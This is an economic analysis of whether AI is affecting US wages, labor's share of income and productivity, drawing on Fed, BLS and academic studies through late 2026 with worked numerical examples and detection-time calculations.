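In the ADP payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that inflation-adjusted base pay grew at similar rates across ages and levels of exposure to AI. Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions, company shares and tips, which are largest in some of the most exposed occupations. Suppose a software developer earns a $120,000 salary plus $60,000 in bonuses and shares. If her employer halves the bonuses and shares, her total pay falls by a sixth, but her base pay doesn't change.

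The researchers also separated workers who stayed with the same employer from new hires. Among those who stayed, base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, though not especially for young workers. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure. For older new hires, starting pay grew slightly faster in exposed jobs. These differences were all small compared with the gap in young workers' employment.

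AI may have raised the value of some workers' skills and lowered the value of others', so that the effects on pay roughly cancel out. *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Davis, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, February 2026) finds some evidence for this. In the 10 percent of industries most exposed to AI, average weekly pay had risen 8.5 percent since the fall of 2022, compared with 7.5 percent nationally, even though employment in those industries had fallen 1 percent. Across 205 occupations, pay growth was unrelated to AI exposure.

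Davis then took into account how much each occupation rewards experience. This experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds beginners' pay, is below 10 percent for fast-food cooks and above 100 percent for lawyers and credit analysts. The next table shows how an occupation's annual pay growth differs when its exposure is one standard deviation higher.

| Experience premium | Difference in annual pay growth (percentage points) |
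|---|---|
| None | −0.28 |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05, indistinguishable from zero |
| 90th percentile of occupations | +0.2 |

Davis again explains this by saying that AI replaces codified knowledge but not tacit knowledge. AI can replace veterans as easily as beginners where experience adds little, but where experience adds a lot, AI takes over the beginners' tasks and leaves experienced people more time for the work only they can do. The pattern fits the employment data well, but the effects are small, and occupations that reward experience differ from others in many ways.

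Comparisons between occupations also leave out people who never get a job exposed to AI, such as the graduates in the Census Bureau study who went into lower-paying sectors. The average salary of programmers doesn't include the lower pay of someone who wanted to be a programmer but became a shop assistant.

### Why pay may react later than hiring

The differences in pay may also be small because pay hasn't had time to adjust. A firm can stop hiring in a day, but contracts and annual pay reviews often fix salaries for a year or more. Employers also avoid cutting pay because cuts damage morale and may drive away the best staff.

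Many employers instead reduce real pay by giving raises smaller than inflation. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly compensation in nonfarm businesses rose 4.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but only 1.0 percent after inflation, which implies prices rose by about 3.5 percent. At that rate, a pay freeze would take about three years to reduce real pay by 10 percent.

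Pay for new hires should adjust faster, since they have no old salary to protect. There is no clear effect on young people's starting pay, which is some evidence against the idea that contracts explain everything. But employers may not want to offer new hires much less than they pay existing staff in similar jobs, and may prefer not to hire at all.

### How average pay can rise when nobody gets a raise

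Average pay also changes when the mix of workers changes. Say the bookkeeping firm has four junior employees earning $40,000 each and six senior ones earning $70,000 each, for an average of $58,000. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them because AI does their work, the average rises almost 8 percent, to $62,500, although nobody has received a raise. Even if the firm then cut everyone's pay by 5 percent, the average would be $59,375, still above the original $58,000.

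The effect is usually much smaller across a whole occupation. Workers aged 22 to 25 were 7.4 percent of the workforce in the Stanford lab's ADP sample. If they earn 60 percent as much as their older colleagues and their number falls by 11 percent, average pay rises by only 0.3 percent. A change in the mix of workers could therefore be hiding a small fall in pay in the ADP data, but not a large one. The slower pay growth among people who stayed in exposed jobs suggests that there may be such a fall.

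The same effect could explain part of Davis's result, because losing beginners raises average pay most where they earn much less than everyone else. If they earn half as much, the same 11 percent fall in their number raises average pay by about 0.4 percent over three and a half years, or 0.1 percentage points a year. That is about half the increase Davis found at the 90th percentile. The effect can't explain the slower pay growth in jobs with no experience premium, since beginners there earn as much as everyone else.

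### Labor's share

Labor's share of income is workers' total compensation, including benefits, divided by the value of what businesses produce. If a bookkeeping firm produces $20,000 worth of services a week and spends $12,000 on compensation, labor's share is 60 percent. If AI raises output to $22,000 and compensation stays the same, the share falls to about 55 percent. It also falls if compensation rises by less than the 10 percent growth in output, so workers can get raises while their share shrinks.

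In the United States, the share is at a record low.

| Quarter | Labor's share of nonfarm business output | Later revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 1960 | 66.2% | |
| Q1 2000 | 63.9% | |
| Q1 2025 | 55.3% | |
| Q3 2025 | 53.8% | Revised upward |
| Q1 2026 | 54.1% | 53.7%, then 53.6% |
| Q2 2026 | 52.9% | 52.8%, then at least 53.0% |
| Q3 2026 | 53.0% | Next estimate due December 8, 2026 |

The 1960 figure comes from Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, and the 2000 figure from the newsletter Popular Information. The early 2025 figure comes from International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). The first estimates for the next three quarters in the table come from Fortune (2026), the job site Indeed's research arm Hiring Lab, and GDN Online.

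The revisions are large enough to matter. The 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025 was a record low when it was published. The 54.1 percent for early 2026 was also a record low when published, but only because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had since raised the earlier figure. The Bureau describes the latest figure, 53.0 percent, as the lowest since the series began in 1947, so its autumn revision must have raised the second-quarter figure from 52.8 percent to at least 53.0 percent.

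A broader measure of labor's share is also at a record low. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of all income earned in the US economy in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year since at least 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

### A long decline

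These records are weak evidence that AI is replacing workers, because labor's share of income was falling long before AI could do much office work. The share mostly stayed between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). By 2010 it had fallen to roughly 54 to 57 percent, where it remained for most of the next 15 years.

The usual explanations for the decline in labor's share include weaker unions and the movement of well-paid manufacturing work abroad. Older kinds of automation could also have contributed, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's model predicts. Some of the decline may come from how business owners report their income. If a dentist who owns her practice starts taking her earnings as profit instead of salary, labor's measured share falls, even though she does the same work for the same money. International Business Times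 reports that economists disagree about how much each cause matters.

The recent decline in labor's share has been unusually fast. The share fell by about 0.34 percentage points a year between early 2000 and early 2025, then by 2.3 points over the next year and a half, or about 1.5 points a year. But that comparison mixes figures from before and after the autumn revision, and the share is always volatile. FRED's *Business Sector* (2026), a St. Louis Fed database page for a similar series that includes farms, shows quarterly changes over the past five quarters ranging from a rise at an annual rate of 1.8 percent to a fall at an annual rate of 4.9 percent.

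Recent productivity figures don't point clearly to AI either. Output per hour has grown at about its average pace over the past year, while real pay has grown unusually slowly. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reports that EY-Parthenon's chief economist, Gregory Daco, argues that the productivity gains so far predate AI. Even Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which rates capital's share as strong evidence of transformation, describes the rise in that share as a continuation of the historical trend.

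### What a break from the trend would look like

If labor's share keeps falling at its average pace since 2000, it will be about 51.5 percent at the end of 2030. At the pace of the past year and a half, it would be about 46.5 percent. A reading that was in the upper 40s even after revisions would be hard to explain as a continuation of the trend since 2000.

A fall in labor's share of income would be better evidence of transformative AI if productivity growth sped up at the same time, because weaker unions can reduce labor's share without raising output per hour. If AI is the cause, the fall should also be largest in industries that use AI heavily, and pay should eventually show signs of weakness among experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI.

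Even then, AI might be enriching its owners without replacing many workers. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that a few winning AI companies could capture most of the gains and push labor's share down further. But Reuters also quotes him as seeing "relatively little displacement" so far. Very high profits at companies that sell AI would reduce the national labor share even if their customers kept all their staff. To find out whether AI is replacing labor, researchers would need to check whether labor's share is falling at the firms that use it.

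## Productivity in industries that use AI heavily

If AI is making work more productive, output per hour should rise first in the industries that use it most. The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, may be an early example. Its output per worker grew 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But the sector has only 1.8 percent of US jobs, so even a large gain there has a limited effect on national figures.

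### From industries to the whole economy

National productivity growth is roughly the sum of what happens inside industries and what happens when work shifts between them:

national growth ≈ Σ (vᵢ × gᵢ) + Σ ((vᵢ − hᵢ) × nᵢ)

For each industry i, v is its share of the value of output, g its productivity growth, h its share of hours worked and n the growth in its hours. The second sum is positive when hours grow fastest in industries where an hour of work produces more than average.

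This second sum can cancel much of an industry's gain. In the St. Louis Fed's data, a worker in the information sector produced about $585,000 a year in early 2024, about four times the national average. The sector accounts for roughly 7.3 percent of output. Suppose it produced the same output with 10 percent fewer hours. The first sum would add about 0.73 points to national productivity growth. The second would subtract about 0.55 points because the lost hours were unusually productive, so national productivity would rise by only about 0.18 percent.

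In July 2026, the Dallas Fed economist Scott Davis applied a similar breakdown in *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity* to the three sectors with the highest AI exposure on Felten and colleagues' score: information, finance and insurance, and professional and technical services. He reports that productivity in these sectors has grown 3.7 percent a year since the beginning of 2024, compared with 1.7 percent in the rest of the economy. The three sectors account for 16 percent of hours but 40 percent of the national productivity gain.

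Forty percent of the national growth rate of 2.4 percent is 0.96 percentage points. Sectors growing at 3.7 percent must produce about 26 percent of output to contribute that much.

| | Share of output | Productivity growth per year | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three exposed sectors | 26% | 3.7% | 0.96 |
| Rest of the economy | 74% | 1.7% | 1.26 |
| Shifts between industries, and rounding | | | 0.18 |
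| **Whole economy** | 100% | | **2.4** |

If the three sectors had grown only as fast as the rest, national growth would have been about half a percentage point lower. AI could have added at most that much through their faster growth, and probably added less, because some of these sectors grew quickly long before generative AI. Output per worker in the information sector has risen by an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010, compared with 1.2 percent nationally. Evidence of AI's effect therefore has to come from a rise in the growth rate, and the information sector's growth in the latest year was about 6 percentage points above its average.

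### Adoption and growth in the United States

In February 2026, Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller of the Kansas City Fed tested whether productivity had grown faster in industries where more firms used AI. They compared the share of firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI with the Chicago Fed's quarterly figures on output per hour, which cover 87 industries. From late 2023 to mid-2025, annual productivity growth was about 2 percentage points higher in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. Adoption accounted for 19 percent of the variation in growth between industries.

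They then tested whether adoption could explain which industries had raised national productivity growth compared with the 2010s, and found that it accounted for only 3 percent of the variation. One reason is that an industry's contribution depends on its size as well as its own growth. An industry with 1 percent of output that speeds up by 5 points adds 0.05 points to national growth, while one with 10 percent of output that speeds up by 1 point adds twice as much. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, even though fewer manufacturers reported using AI. Another reason is that the second test compares each industry with its own past, so continued fast growth doesn't count as an increase.

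The gains were also concentrated. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries from the lowest contribution to the highest and added up the contributions in that order. From late 2022 to mid-2025, the running total stayed below zero until it included industries producing about 64 percent of output. The remaining industries, with just over a third of output, therefore provided all the net growth. The four largest contributors were retail trade, real estate, information, and professional services.

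Growth in the 2010s was slower but more evenly spread across industries. The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because one period is less than three years long and the other is ten. A few good or bad quarters can put an industry at the top or bottom of the ranking over a short period, but they tend to average out over a decade.

*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) compared industries using workers' own estimates of the time AI saves them. Industries where AI saved workers 1 percentage point more of their time grew 2.7 points faster relative to their pre-pandemic trend, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. The correlation was a modest 0.32.

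That relationship is suspiciously strong. If AI saves 1 percent of working time and people use all of it to produce more, output per hour rises by about 1 percent, not 2.7 percent. Some of the saved time may not raise output. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* points out that workers who finish early without telling their employers may take a break.

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that US industries where 10 percentage points more workers used AI gained an extra 2.9 points of productivity between 2022 and 2025, relative to their earlier trends. In its survey, 43 percent of US workers used AI, which saved 2.3 percent of all working time. At that rate, 10 points more adoption should save about half a percent of working time, which would explain less than a fifth of the extra growth. AI may also improve the quality of work or save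 time that workers don't notice. But much of the extra growth probably comes from something else that AI-using industries have in common.

Bass and Leukhina (2025), in *Industry-Level Growth, AI Use and the U.S. Postpandemic Recovery*, found that productivity had grown faster both in industries with more AI use and in those with more college-educated workers. Education could therefore help explain the link between AI use and productivity growth. Growth could also lead to more AI use, since fast-growing firms have more money to spend on it.

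Experiments avoid this problem by assigning access to AI at random. Bick and colleagues describe one with nearly 5,000 software developers at three large companies, in which those with access to an AI tool completed 26 percent more tasks. AI can clearly raise productivity at particular kinds of work. But a gain of this size doesn't carry over directly to an industry, because developers also spend time on other things, and other experiments have found that AI makes results worse on tasks it is bad at.

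### The same industries in Europe

Davis found no correlation between a sector's exposure to AI and its recent productivity growth in the European Union as a whole. If information, finance and professional services were growing quickly in the United States for reasons common to rich countries, they should be growing quickly in Europe too. Exposure scores reflect what AI could do, so they are the same in both places, but Americans use AI more. At the end of 2025, use of Claude per working-age person was 3.69 times the world average in the United States and 1.85 times in the EU.

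Use also varies widely within Europe, from 1.41 times the world average in Poland to 3.05 times in Estonia. Davis calculated the relationship between exposure and productivity growth separately for each major EU country and found it was stronger where people used Claude more. It was weak in Germany and Spain, which rank low in use. The United States fitted the pattern almost exactly.

This is better evidence than the American figures alone, but Davis stresses that it is still a correlation. It rests on a small number of countries, and Claude is only one AI product. Countries that use a lot of AI may also have better-run firms, which might have become more productive anyway. Bick and colleagues cite a 2023 British survey in which 20 percent of firms in the top tenth for management quality used AI, compared with 2 percent in the bottom tenth.

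Bick and colleagues' European analysis addresses some of these objections. They compared AI adoption, as reported by firms in an EU survey, with productivity growth by industry in 29 countries. They adjusted for each country's overall growth and each industry's usual growth across Europe, so fast growth in Swedish finance would count as evidence only if it outpaced both Swedish industry in general and finance elsewhere. AI adoption that was 10 percentage points higher was associated with 2 to 5 percentage points more productivity growth over the periods 2019–2024 and 2022–2024.

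The same test for 2015–2019, when AI could hardly have mattered, showed only a small, insignificant relationship. That makes it less likely that productivity had always grown faster in the industries that use AI, but it doesn't rule out a change during the pandemic. AI adoption by European firms was roughly flat from 2021 to 2023 and then more than doubled, so most of the productivity growth in the longer period came before most of the adoption. Firms that had moved their business online in 2020 may have done well first and bought AI later.

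The results don't contradict Davis's finding for the EU. An industry's potential to use AI may predict little about its productivity where few firms have adopted it, while differences in actual use still matter.

### Counting capital and purchased services

An industry's output per hour can rise because firms add equipment, which TFP already accounts for, or because they buy services that their own staff used to provide. For individual industries, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) therefore also counts energy, materials and purchased services as inputs.

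Suppose the bookkeeping firm subscribes to an AI system for $1,500 a week, and the same staff then produce $22,000 worth of services a week instead of $20,000. Output per hour rises 10 percent. But the firm's total inputs also rise, from $20,000 to $21,500, or 7.5 percent, so its TFP rises by only about 2 percent, and most of the gain in output per hour comes from the added spending on AI.

In 2025, TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service's summary of BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* of November 20, 2026. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) reports gains in 13 of 21 industries in 2024, led by retail trade and agriculture. The two lists of industries differ slightly, but gains became less common while AI use was spreading. The leading industries were also not the ones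 most exposed to AI. In wholesale trade, output per hour rose 4.4 percent in 2025 as output grew and hours fell, according to BLS's *Productivity*.

These counts are evidence against a broad rise in TFP, but they give small and large industries equal weight and don't settle whether the gains in the three exposed sectors remain in TFP. Earlier BLS figures for those sectors are mixed. In finance and insurance, greater use of purchased services contributed notably to growth in output per hour in 2024, much as in the bookkeeping example. TFP added 0.3 percentage points a year more to business output growth in 2019–2024 than in 2007–2019, and professional and technical services provided about 0.2 of those points. That gain remains after counting capital, though the period began three years before ChatGPT.

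Highfill and Samuels looked for a break in growth in 2022. They split 61 private industries into those in the quarter of sectors where the most firms used AI and those in the remaining sectors, then compared growth before and after the end of 2021.

| Average growth per year | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.75% | 2.01% | +1.26 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.47% | −0.41% | −0.88 |
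| Output per hour, AI-intensive industries | 2.91% | 2.99% | +0.08 |
| Output per hour, other industries | 1.24% | 0.02% | −1.22 |

The difference-in-differences estimate for TFP is a highly significant 2.1 points a year, but about 40 percent of it comes from the slump in the other industries. That slump accounts for nearly all of the 1.3-point estimate for output per hour, because growth in the AI-intensive industries hardly changed. AI could be responsible for the difference only if those industries would otherwise have slowed down as much as the rest.

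The TFP estimate also looks too large for the amount of AI in use. In 2022, an industry could rank in the top quarter for AI use with only about 7 percent of its firms using it. Even if those firms produced a fifth of the output in these industries, AI would have had to raise their TFP growth by more than 10 percentage points a year to raise average TFP growth by 2.1 points.

The result is also sensitive to which sectors count as AI-intensive. When Highfill and Samuels instead chose the sectors by their AI use in 2018, finance and insurance replaced educational services, and the other four sectors stayed the same. That one substitution cut the TFP estimate to 0.9 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

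### Makers and users in the 1990s

In the 1990s, the first large productivity gains from information technology came from producing it. Highfill and Samuels describe a consensus among economists that IT production was the main source of US TFP growth in the mid-1990s and early 2000s. A chip factory that made much faster chips with similar amounts of labor and equipment had a large rise in TFP. An insurance company that bought the faster computers could get more done per hour, but much of that gain came from the extra capital rather than from higher TFP. In 2002, the economist Kevin Stiroh separated IT producers from IT users and found that IT investment was associated with faster growth in output per hour but not in TFP. Retailers and other heavy users of computers made large TFP gains mainly after 2000, once they had reorganized around the technology.

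If AI follows the same order, strong growth in a few technology industries could be an early stage of broader growth, or it could remain a boom in making AI. The Kansas City Fed's figures fit both possibilities. Within the information sector, the contribution to growth shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications toward publishing (which includes software) and toward data processing and hosting. Within professional services, the gains were concentrated in computer systems design and a mixed group of other services. These industries include many of the firms that build AI or rent out the computers it runs on.

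A hosting company can raise its output per worker without its staff using any AI. A company with 1,000 employees and $500 million of output a year might build a data center, hire 20 people to run it and rent the computing power to AI developers for another $100 million a year. Its output per worker would rise from $500,000 to about $588,000, or nearly 18 percent. Its total factor productivity (TFP) might not rise at all, because the data center adds so much to the company's capital.

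Unlike Stiroh's work, none of the studies described here cleanly separates makers from users. Highfill and Samuels chose not to try, because even the main AI producers sell many other things. Until a study does, productivity growth in industries that buy AI but don't make it, such as insurance or legal services, is more informative than productivity growth in the information sector.

### Measuring what services produce

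The output of insurance and legal services is also hard to measure. Statisticians usually estimate the quantity of a service by dividing revenue by a price index, so any error in the index becomes an error in estimated productivity.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm charges $100 for a tax return. AI halves the work, the firm cuts its price to $80, and customers order 25 percent more returns. Revenue stays the same. A price index based on the price of a return falls by 20 percent, and measured output correctly rises by 25 percent. But if the index follows the firm's hourly rate, which hasn't changed, measured output doesn't rise.

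The price of AI itself is even harder to measure. If an AI supplier doubles the quality of its system and charges the same subscription, the statistics would show its output doubling if the price index fully adjusted for quality, and no change if the index made no adjustment. With the full adjustment, the statistics would also count the supplier's customers as using twice as much purchased AI to produce their own output. An error in the index can therefore shift measured TFP growth between the makers of AI and its users, and largely cancel out in the national total when the customers are other US businesses. Many firms also get AI free or bundled with other software, and the statistics may not count it as a separate input.

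Even the data on which firms use AI are unreliable. In the Census Bureau survey that Highfill and Samuels used, the share of firms that didn't know whether they used AI rose from 6.7 percent in 2018 to 24.6 percent in 2022, almost five times the share that said they used it.

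## Aggregate productivity growth

AI can't count as transformative unless its productivity gains spread beyond a few industries to most of the economy. So far the national figures look ordinary. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, which would be faster than in the internet boom of the late 1990s if it continued. But growth over the whole year was only 2.1 percent.

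The next table compares these figures with earlier periods. The averages for the two fast eras come from *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (Williams, 2026), a speech by the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The other figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Postwar years to the early 1970s | About 3% |
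| Mid-1990s to mid-2000s | About 3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s, though not as fast as in the late 1990s. Growth slowed in 2026, even as AI systems improved. The four-quarter rate fell from 2.8 percent in the first quarter to 2.3 percent in the second and 2.1 percent in the third.

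### Revisions

The 3.6 percent figure may not survive. The Bureau revises its quarterly estimates several times, often by half a percentage point or more.

| Quarter | Earlier estimates, in order | Estimate in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.9%, 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8%, 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.8%, 0.3%, 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Q3 2026 | | 3.6% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of labor productivity growth for the last quarter of 2025 from 2.8 percent in March 2026 to 1.6 percent by its June release and 1.2 percent by November. The March figure was promising for anyone expecting an AI boom. The revisions came entirely from output, whose estimated growth fell from 2.6 percent to 1.3 percent and then to 1.0 percent, while the estimated change in hours worked stayed at −0.2 percent.

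Output was also the reason productivity growth for the second quarter of 2026 was revised up. In its September release the Bureau put output growth at 1.7 percent and hours growth at 0.3 percent, which gave productivity growth of 1.4 percent. On September 30 the Bureau of Economic Analysis published its annual update of the national accounts. Output growth for the quarter rose to 2.4 percent and the estimate for hours growth did not change, so productivity growth rose to 2.1 percent.

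Corrections to hours can matter just as much. In March 2026 the Bureau adjusted its payroll figures to match employers' tax records and found that people had worked fewer hours than it had estimated in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. The output estimates didn't change, so measured productivity growth went up. Growth for 2024 rose by 0.2 percentage points, to 3.0 percent.

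That correction could be wrong. *Q1 2026*, Fleming's (2026) quarterly analysis of US productivity, explains that many employers count unauthorized immigrants in the headcount they report to the Bureau but leave them out of their unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. Suppose output grows by 2 percent and hours actually grow by 1 percent. If the insurance reports miss half the growth in hours, measured productivity grows by 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

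Estimates of productivity growth over four quarters are more reliable than estimates for a single quarter. The estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was revised from 0.3 percent in June to 1.4 percent in November, but the estimate for the year ending in that quarter was 2.8 percent in both months.

### How long a change takes to detect

Even without revisions, productivity growth varies too much from year to year for a small change in its trend to stand out. Williams reports that growth over four quarters has ranged from −2 to 7 percent since World War II, averaging just over 2 percent.

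The time needed to detect a change depends on its size and on this variation. If s is the standard deviation of annual growth, the average over n years has a standard error of s/√n. A rise of d percentage points then reaches statistical significance, on average, after:

n = (1.96 × s / d)² years

If s is 1.3 points, a reasonable value for fairly calm times, the formula gives 6.5 years for a one-point rise, so detecting it would take seven full years of data. Even then, random variation would hide the rise about half the time. Raising the chance of detection to 80 percent means replacing 1.96 with 2.8 in the formula, which lengthens the wait to 14 years.

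An s of 1.3 may be too low. In nearly 80 years of data that follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest values are usually about five standard deviations apart, so Williams's range implies an s of about 1.8. The annual figures for 2021 to 2025 also give about 1.8, though mostly because 2022 was a very bad year.

| Rise in annual growth | Years for an even chance, s = 1.3 | Years for an 80% chance, s = 1.3 | Years for an 80% chance, s = 1.8 |
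|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 26 | 53 | 102 |
| 1 point | 7 | 14 | 26 |
| 2 points | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are based on the assumption that researchers know exactly what growth would have been without the change. Comparing two periods is harder. Growth since late 2019 has been 0.7 points higher than in the previous business cycle, but with an s of 1.3 the margin of error on that difference is about 1.2 points, so the increase could be due to chance.

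A lasting one-percentage-point rise in annual productivity growth would be a major economic change. After seven years, output per hour would be about 7 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, yet economists might still disagree about whether growth had risen. The national figures are therefore weak evidence about whether AI is having a modest effect.

Steam power is an extreme case. KfW Research (2026), the research department of a German state-owned bank, estimates that steam added less than 0.01 percentage points to annual British productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, and 0.2 to 0.3 points between 1830 and 1850. With modern statistics and an s of 1.3, a rise of 0.25 points would take about a century to detect.

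Explosive growth, by contrast, would be clear from a single year of data. If AI raised productivity growth by ten percentage points, the annual rate would jump from about 2 percent to about 12 percent, well outside the postwar range. Productivity growth over the past year was ordinary, which is strong evidence that no such jump had begun by the third quarter of 2026.

### What forecasters did in earlier cases

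Economists were slow to recognize past changes in the trend. Productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, but the White House's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of the trend only gradually for most of the decade, then cut it sharply in 1979. Williams found that professional forecasters also took several years to recognize the speedup of the mid-1990s and the slowdown of the mid-2000s.

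This was mostly sensible caution. Williams shows that a simple formula, which economists developed more than 20 years ago, tracks the forecasts closely:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (latest growth − old estimate)

Here k is the fraction of each surprise that forecasters treat as a lasting change. Suppose k is 0.2 a year and true growth jumps from 1.5 to 3 percent. Even if the data contain no noise, the estimated trend is only 1.8 percent after one year, 2.2 percent after three and 2.5 percent after five. A larger k would catch a real change sooner, but it would make forecasters overreact to a single bad year like 2022.

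Another method assumes that productivity growth is always in either a fast or a slow era and estimates the probability of each. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?*, Musalem (2026), the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reported that his staff put the probability of a fast era at 25 percent for the first quarter of 2026. Growth over the latest year was close to 2.25 percent, which is the midpoint if fast eras average 3 percent and slow ones 1.5 percent, so the figures since then should not have changed the estimate much.

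Fleming was more hopeful in the spring, estimating trend growth at 2.5 percent, the strongest since the boom of 1997 to 2005. That estimate comes from a smooth line fitted through the data, and the end of such a line depends heavily on the last few observations. Growth has slowed since then, so the estimate will probably fall.

In a San Francisco Fed letter, *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) found no strong evidence of a high-growth era in two well-known productivity measures. They find some encouragement in the early 1990s, when signals were similarly mixed before growth picked up. But a slow era with a few good years would also produce mixed signals, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that a boom is coming.

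### Other sources of growth

Even if a speedup were confirmed, AI would be only one of several possible explanations. Part of the recent growth is a recovery from the pandemic. In 2022 businesses used 4.0 percent more hours of labor but produced only 2.5 percent more output, so productivity fell by 1.5 percent. It grew by about 2.5 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, but by only about 1.6 percent a year from 2020 to 2025. Starting from 2022 instead of 2020 therefore raises the measured growth rate by almost a percentage point, roughly as much as a modest AI boom would add.

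Musalem thinks much of the recovery came from firms investing in many kinds of automation in response to rapidly rising costs. These included AI, but also ordinary software and machinery.

Slow hiring is hard to interpret. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hours worked grew by 0.2 percent while output grew by 2.3 percent. Firms may have needed few new workers because AI made their existing ones more productive. Or they may have struggled to find workers, partly because of lower immigration, and managed with the people they had.

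Hiring fewer beginners can raise a firm's measured productivity, just as losing them raises its average pay. If the ten-person bookkeeping firm turns away a graduate who would have produced $30 worth of services an hour, its average output per hour stays at $50 instead of falling to about $48.

This has probably had only a tiny effect on national productivity so far. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the payroll sample described earlier, and their total number fell by about 2 percent. If they produce 40 percent less per hour than other workers, their smaller share would have raised average productivity by less than 0.1 percent over three and a half years.

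Building data centers raises output whether or not the AI they run turns out to be useful. According to Musalem, spending on AI equipment and infrastructure has contributed significantly to recent US GDP growth. KfW Research puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple at $227 billion in 2024 and $370 billion in 2025, and expects $651 billion in 2026.

The $281 billion increase in spending in 2026 is roughly 0.9 percent of US GDP. But GDP excludes imports, so a Taiwanese chip adds nothing to US output when an American company installs it. Some of the data centers are also in other countries. If two thirds of the extra spending went abroad, the direct contribution to GDP growth would be about 0.3 percentage points, before adjusting for inflation.

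The immediate effect on productivity would be smaller still, because construction takes labor. If building a data center produces about as much per hour as other work, output and hours rise together and productivity doesn't change. Any larger gain has to come later, from what people do with the computing power.

### How much AI could add

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) from AI by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. This works because producing the same output at lower cost is a gain in TFP. For example, a 10 percent saving on 5 percent of all costs lowers total costs by 0.5 percent.

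Acemoglu uses exposure scores to estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of work. He expects firms to find AI profitable for only about 23 percent of that within ten years, so the share of tasks affected is 4.6 percent. In the experiments he draws on, AI reduced labor costs by 27 percent on average. Labor is a little over half of all costs, so the total saving on these tasks is about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

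Other estimates are much higher. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same framework with other published inputs and got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. In 2023, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that widespread adoption of AI could raise US labor productivity growth by just under 1.5 points a year for a decade. They assumed AI could take over up to a quarter of current work.

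The next table starts from Acemoglu's estimate and changes one input at a time.

| Assumption | Share of work affected | Saving on total costs | TFP gain over ten years | Average per year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| AI affects a quarter of work | 25% | 14.4% | 3.6% | 0.36 |
| AI also does that work without people | 25% | 53% | 13% | 1.3 |

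The estimates differ mainly in whether they assume AI will remain a tool that helps people with a small part of their work or become able to do a large part of it alone. Acemoglu's 27 percent comes from experiments with the chatbots and writing tools of the early 2020s, in which a person still did most of each task. That figure looks too low for 2026, at least in software, where AI agents can finish a day's worth of programming by themselves.

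The low share of tasks is easier to defend for now. Fleming cites MIT FutureTech research which found that in 2025, half of the technology firms in the S&P 500 had deeply integrated AI into their business processes, but fewer than 6 percent of the other firms had. Adoption would have to rise quickly outside technology for the higher estimates to come true within a decade.

None of these calculations can produce explosive growth, because they treat AI as a one-time reduction in the cost of existing tasks and leave out the possibility that AI speeds up invention. The multiplication is also an approximation that works best for small changes. If AI did most of the work in the economy, the remaining bottlenecks and the supply of machines would matter more than the average cost saving.

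National statistics could eventually test the high estimates but not the low one. If annual productivity growth has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, it would take about three years of data to have an even chance of detecting a rise of 1.5 points, about 14 years for a rise of 0.68 points, and more than a thousand years for Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points.

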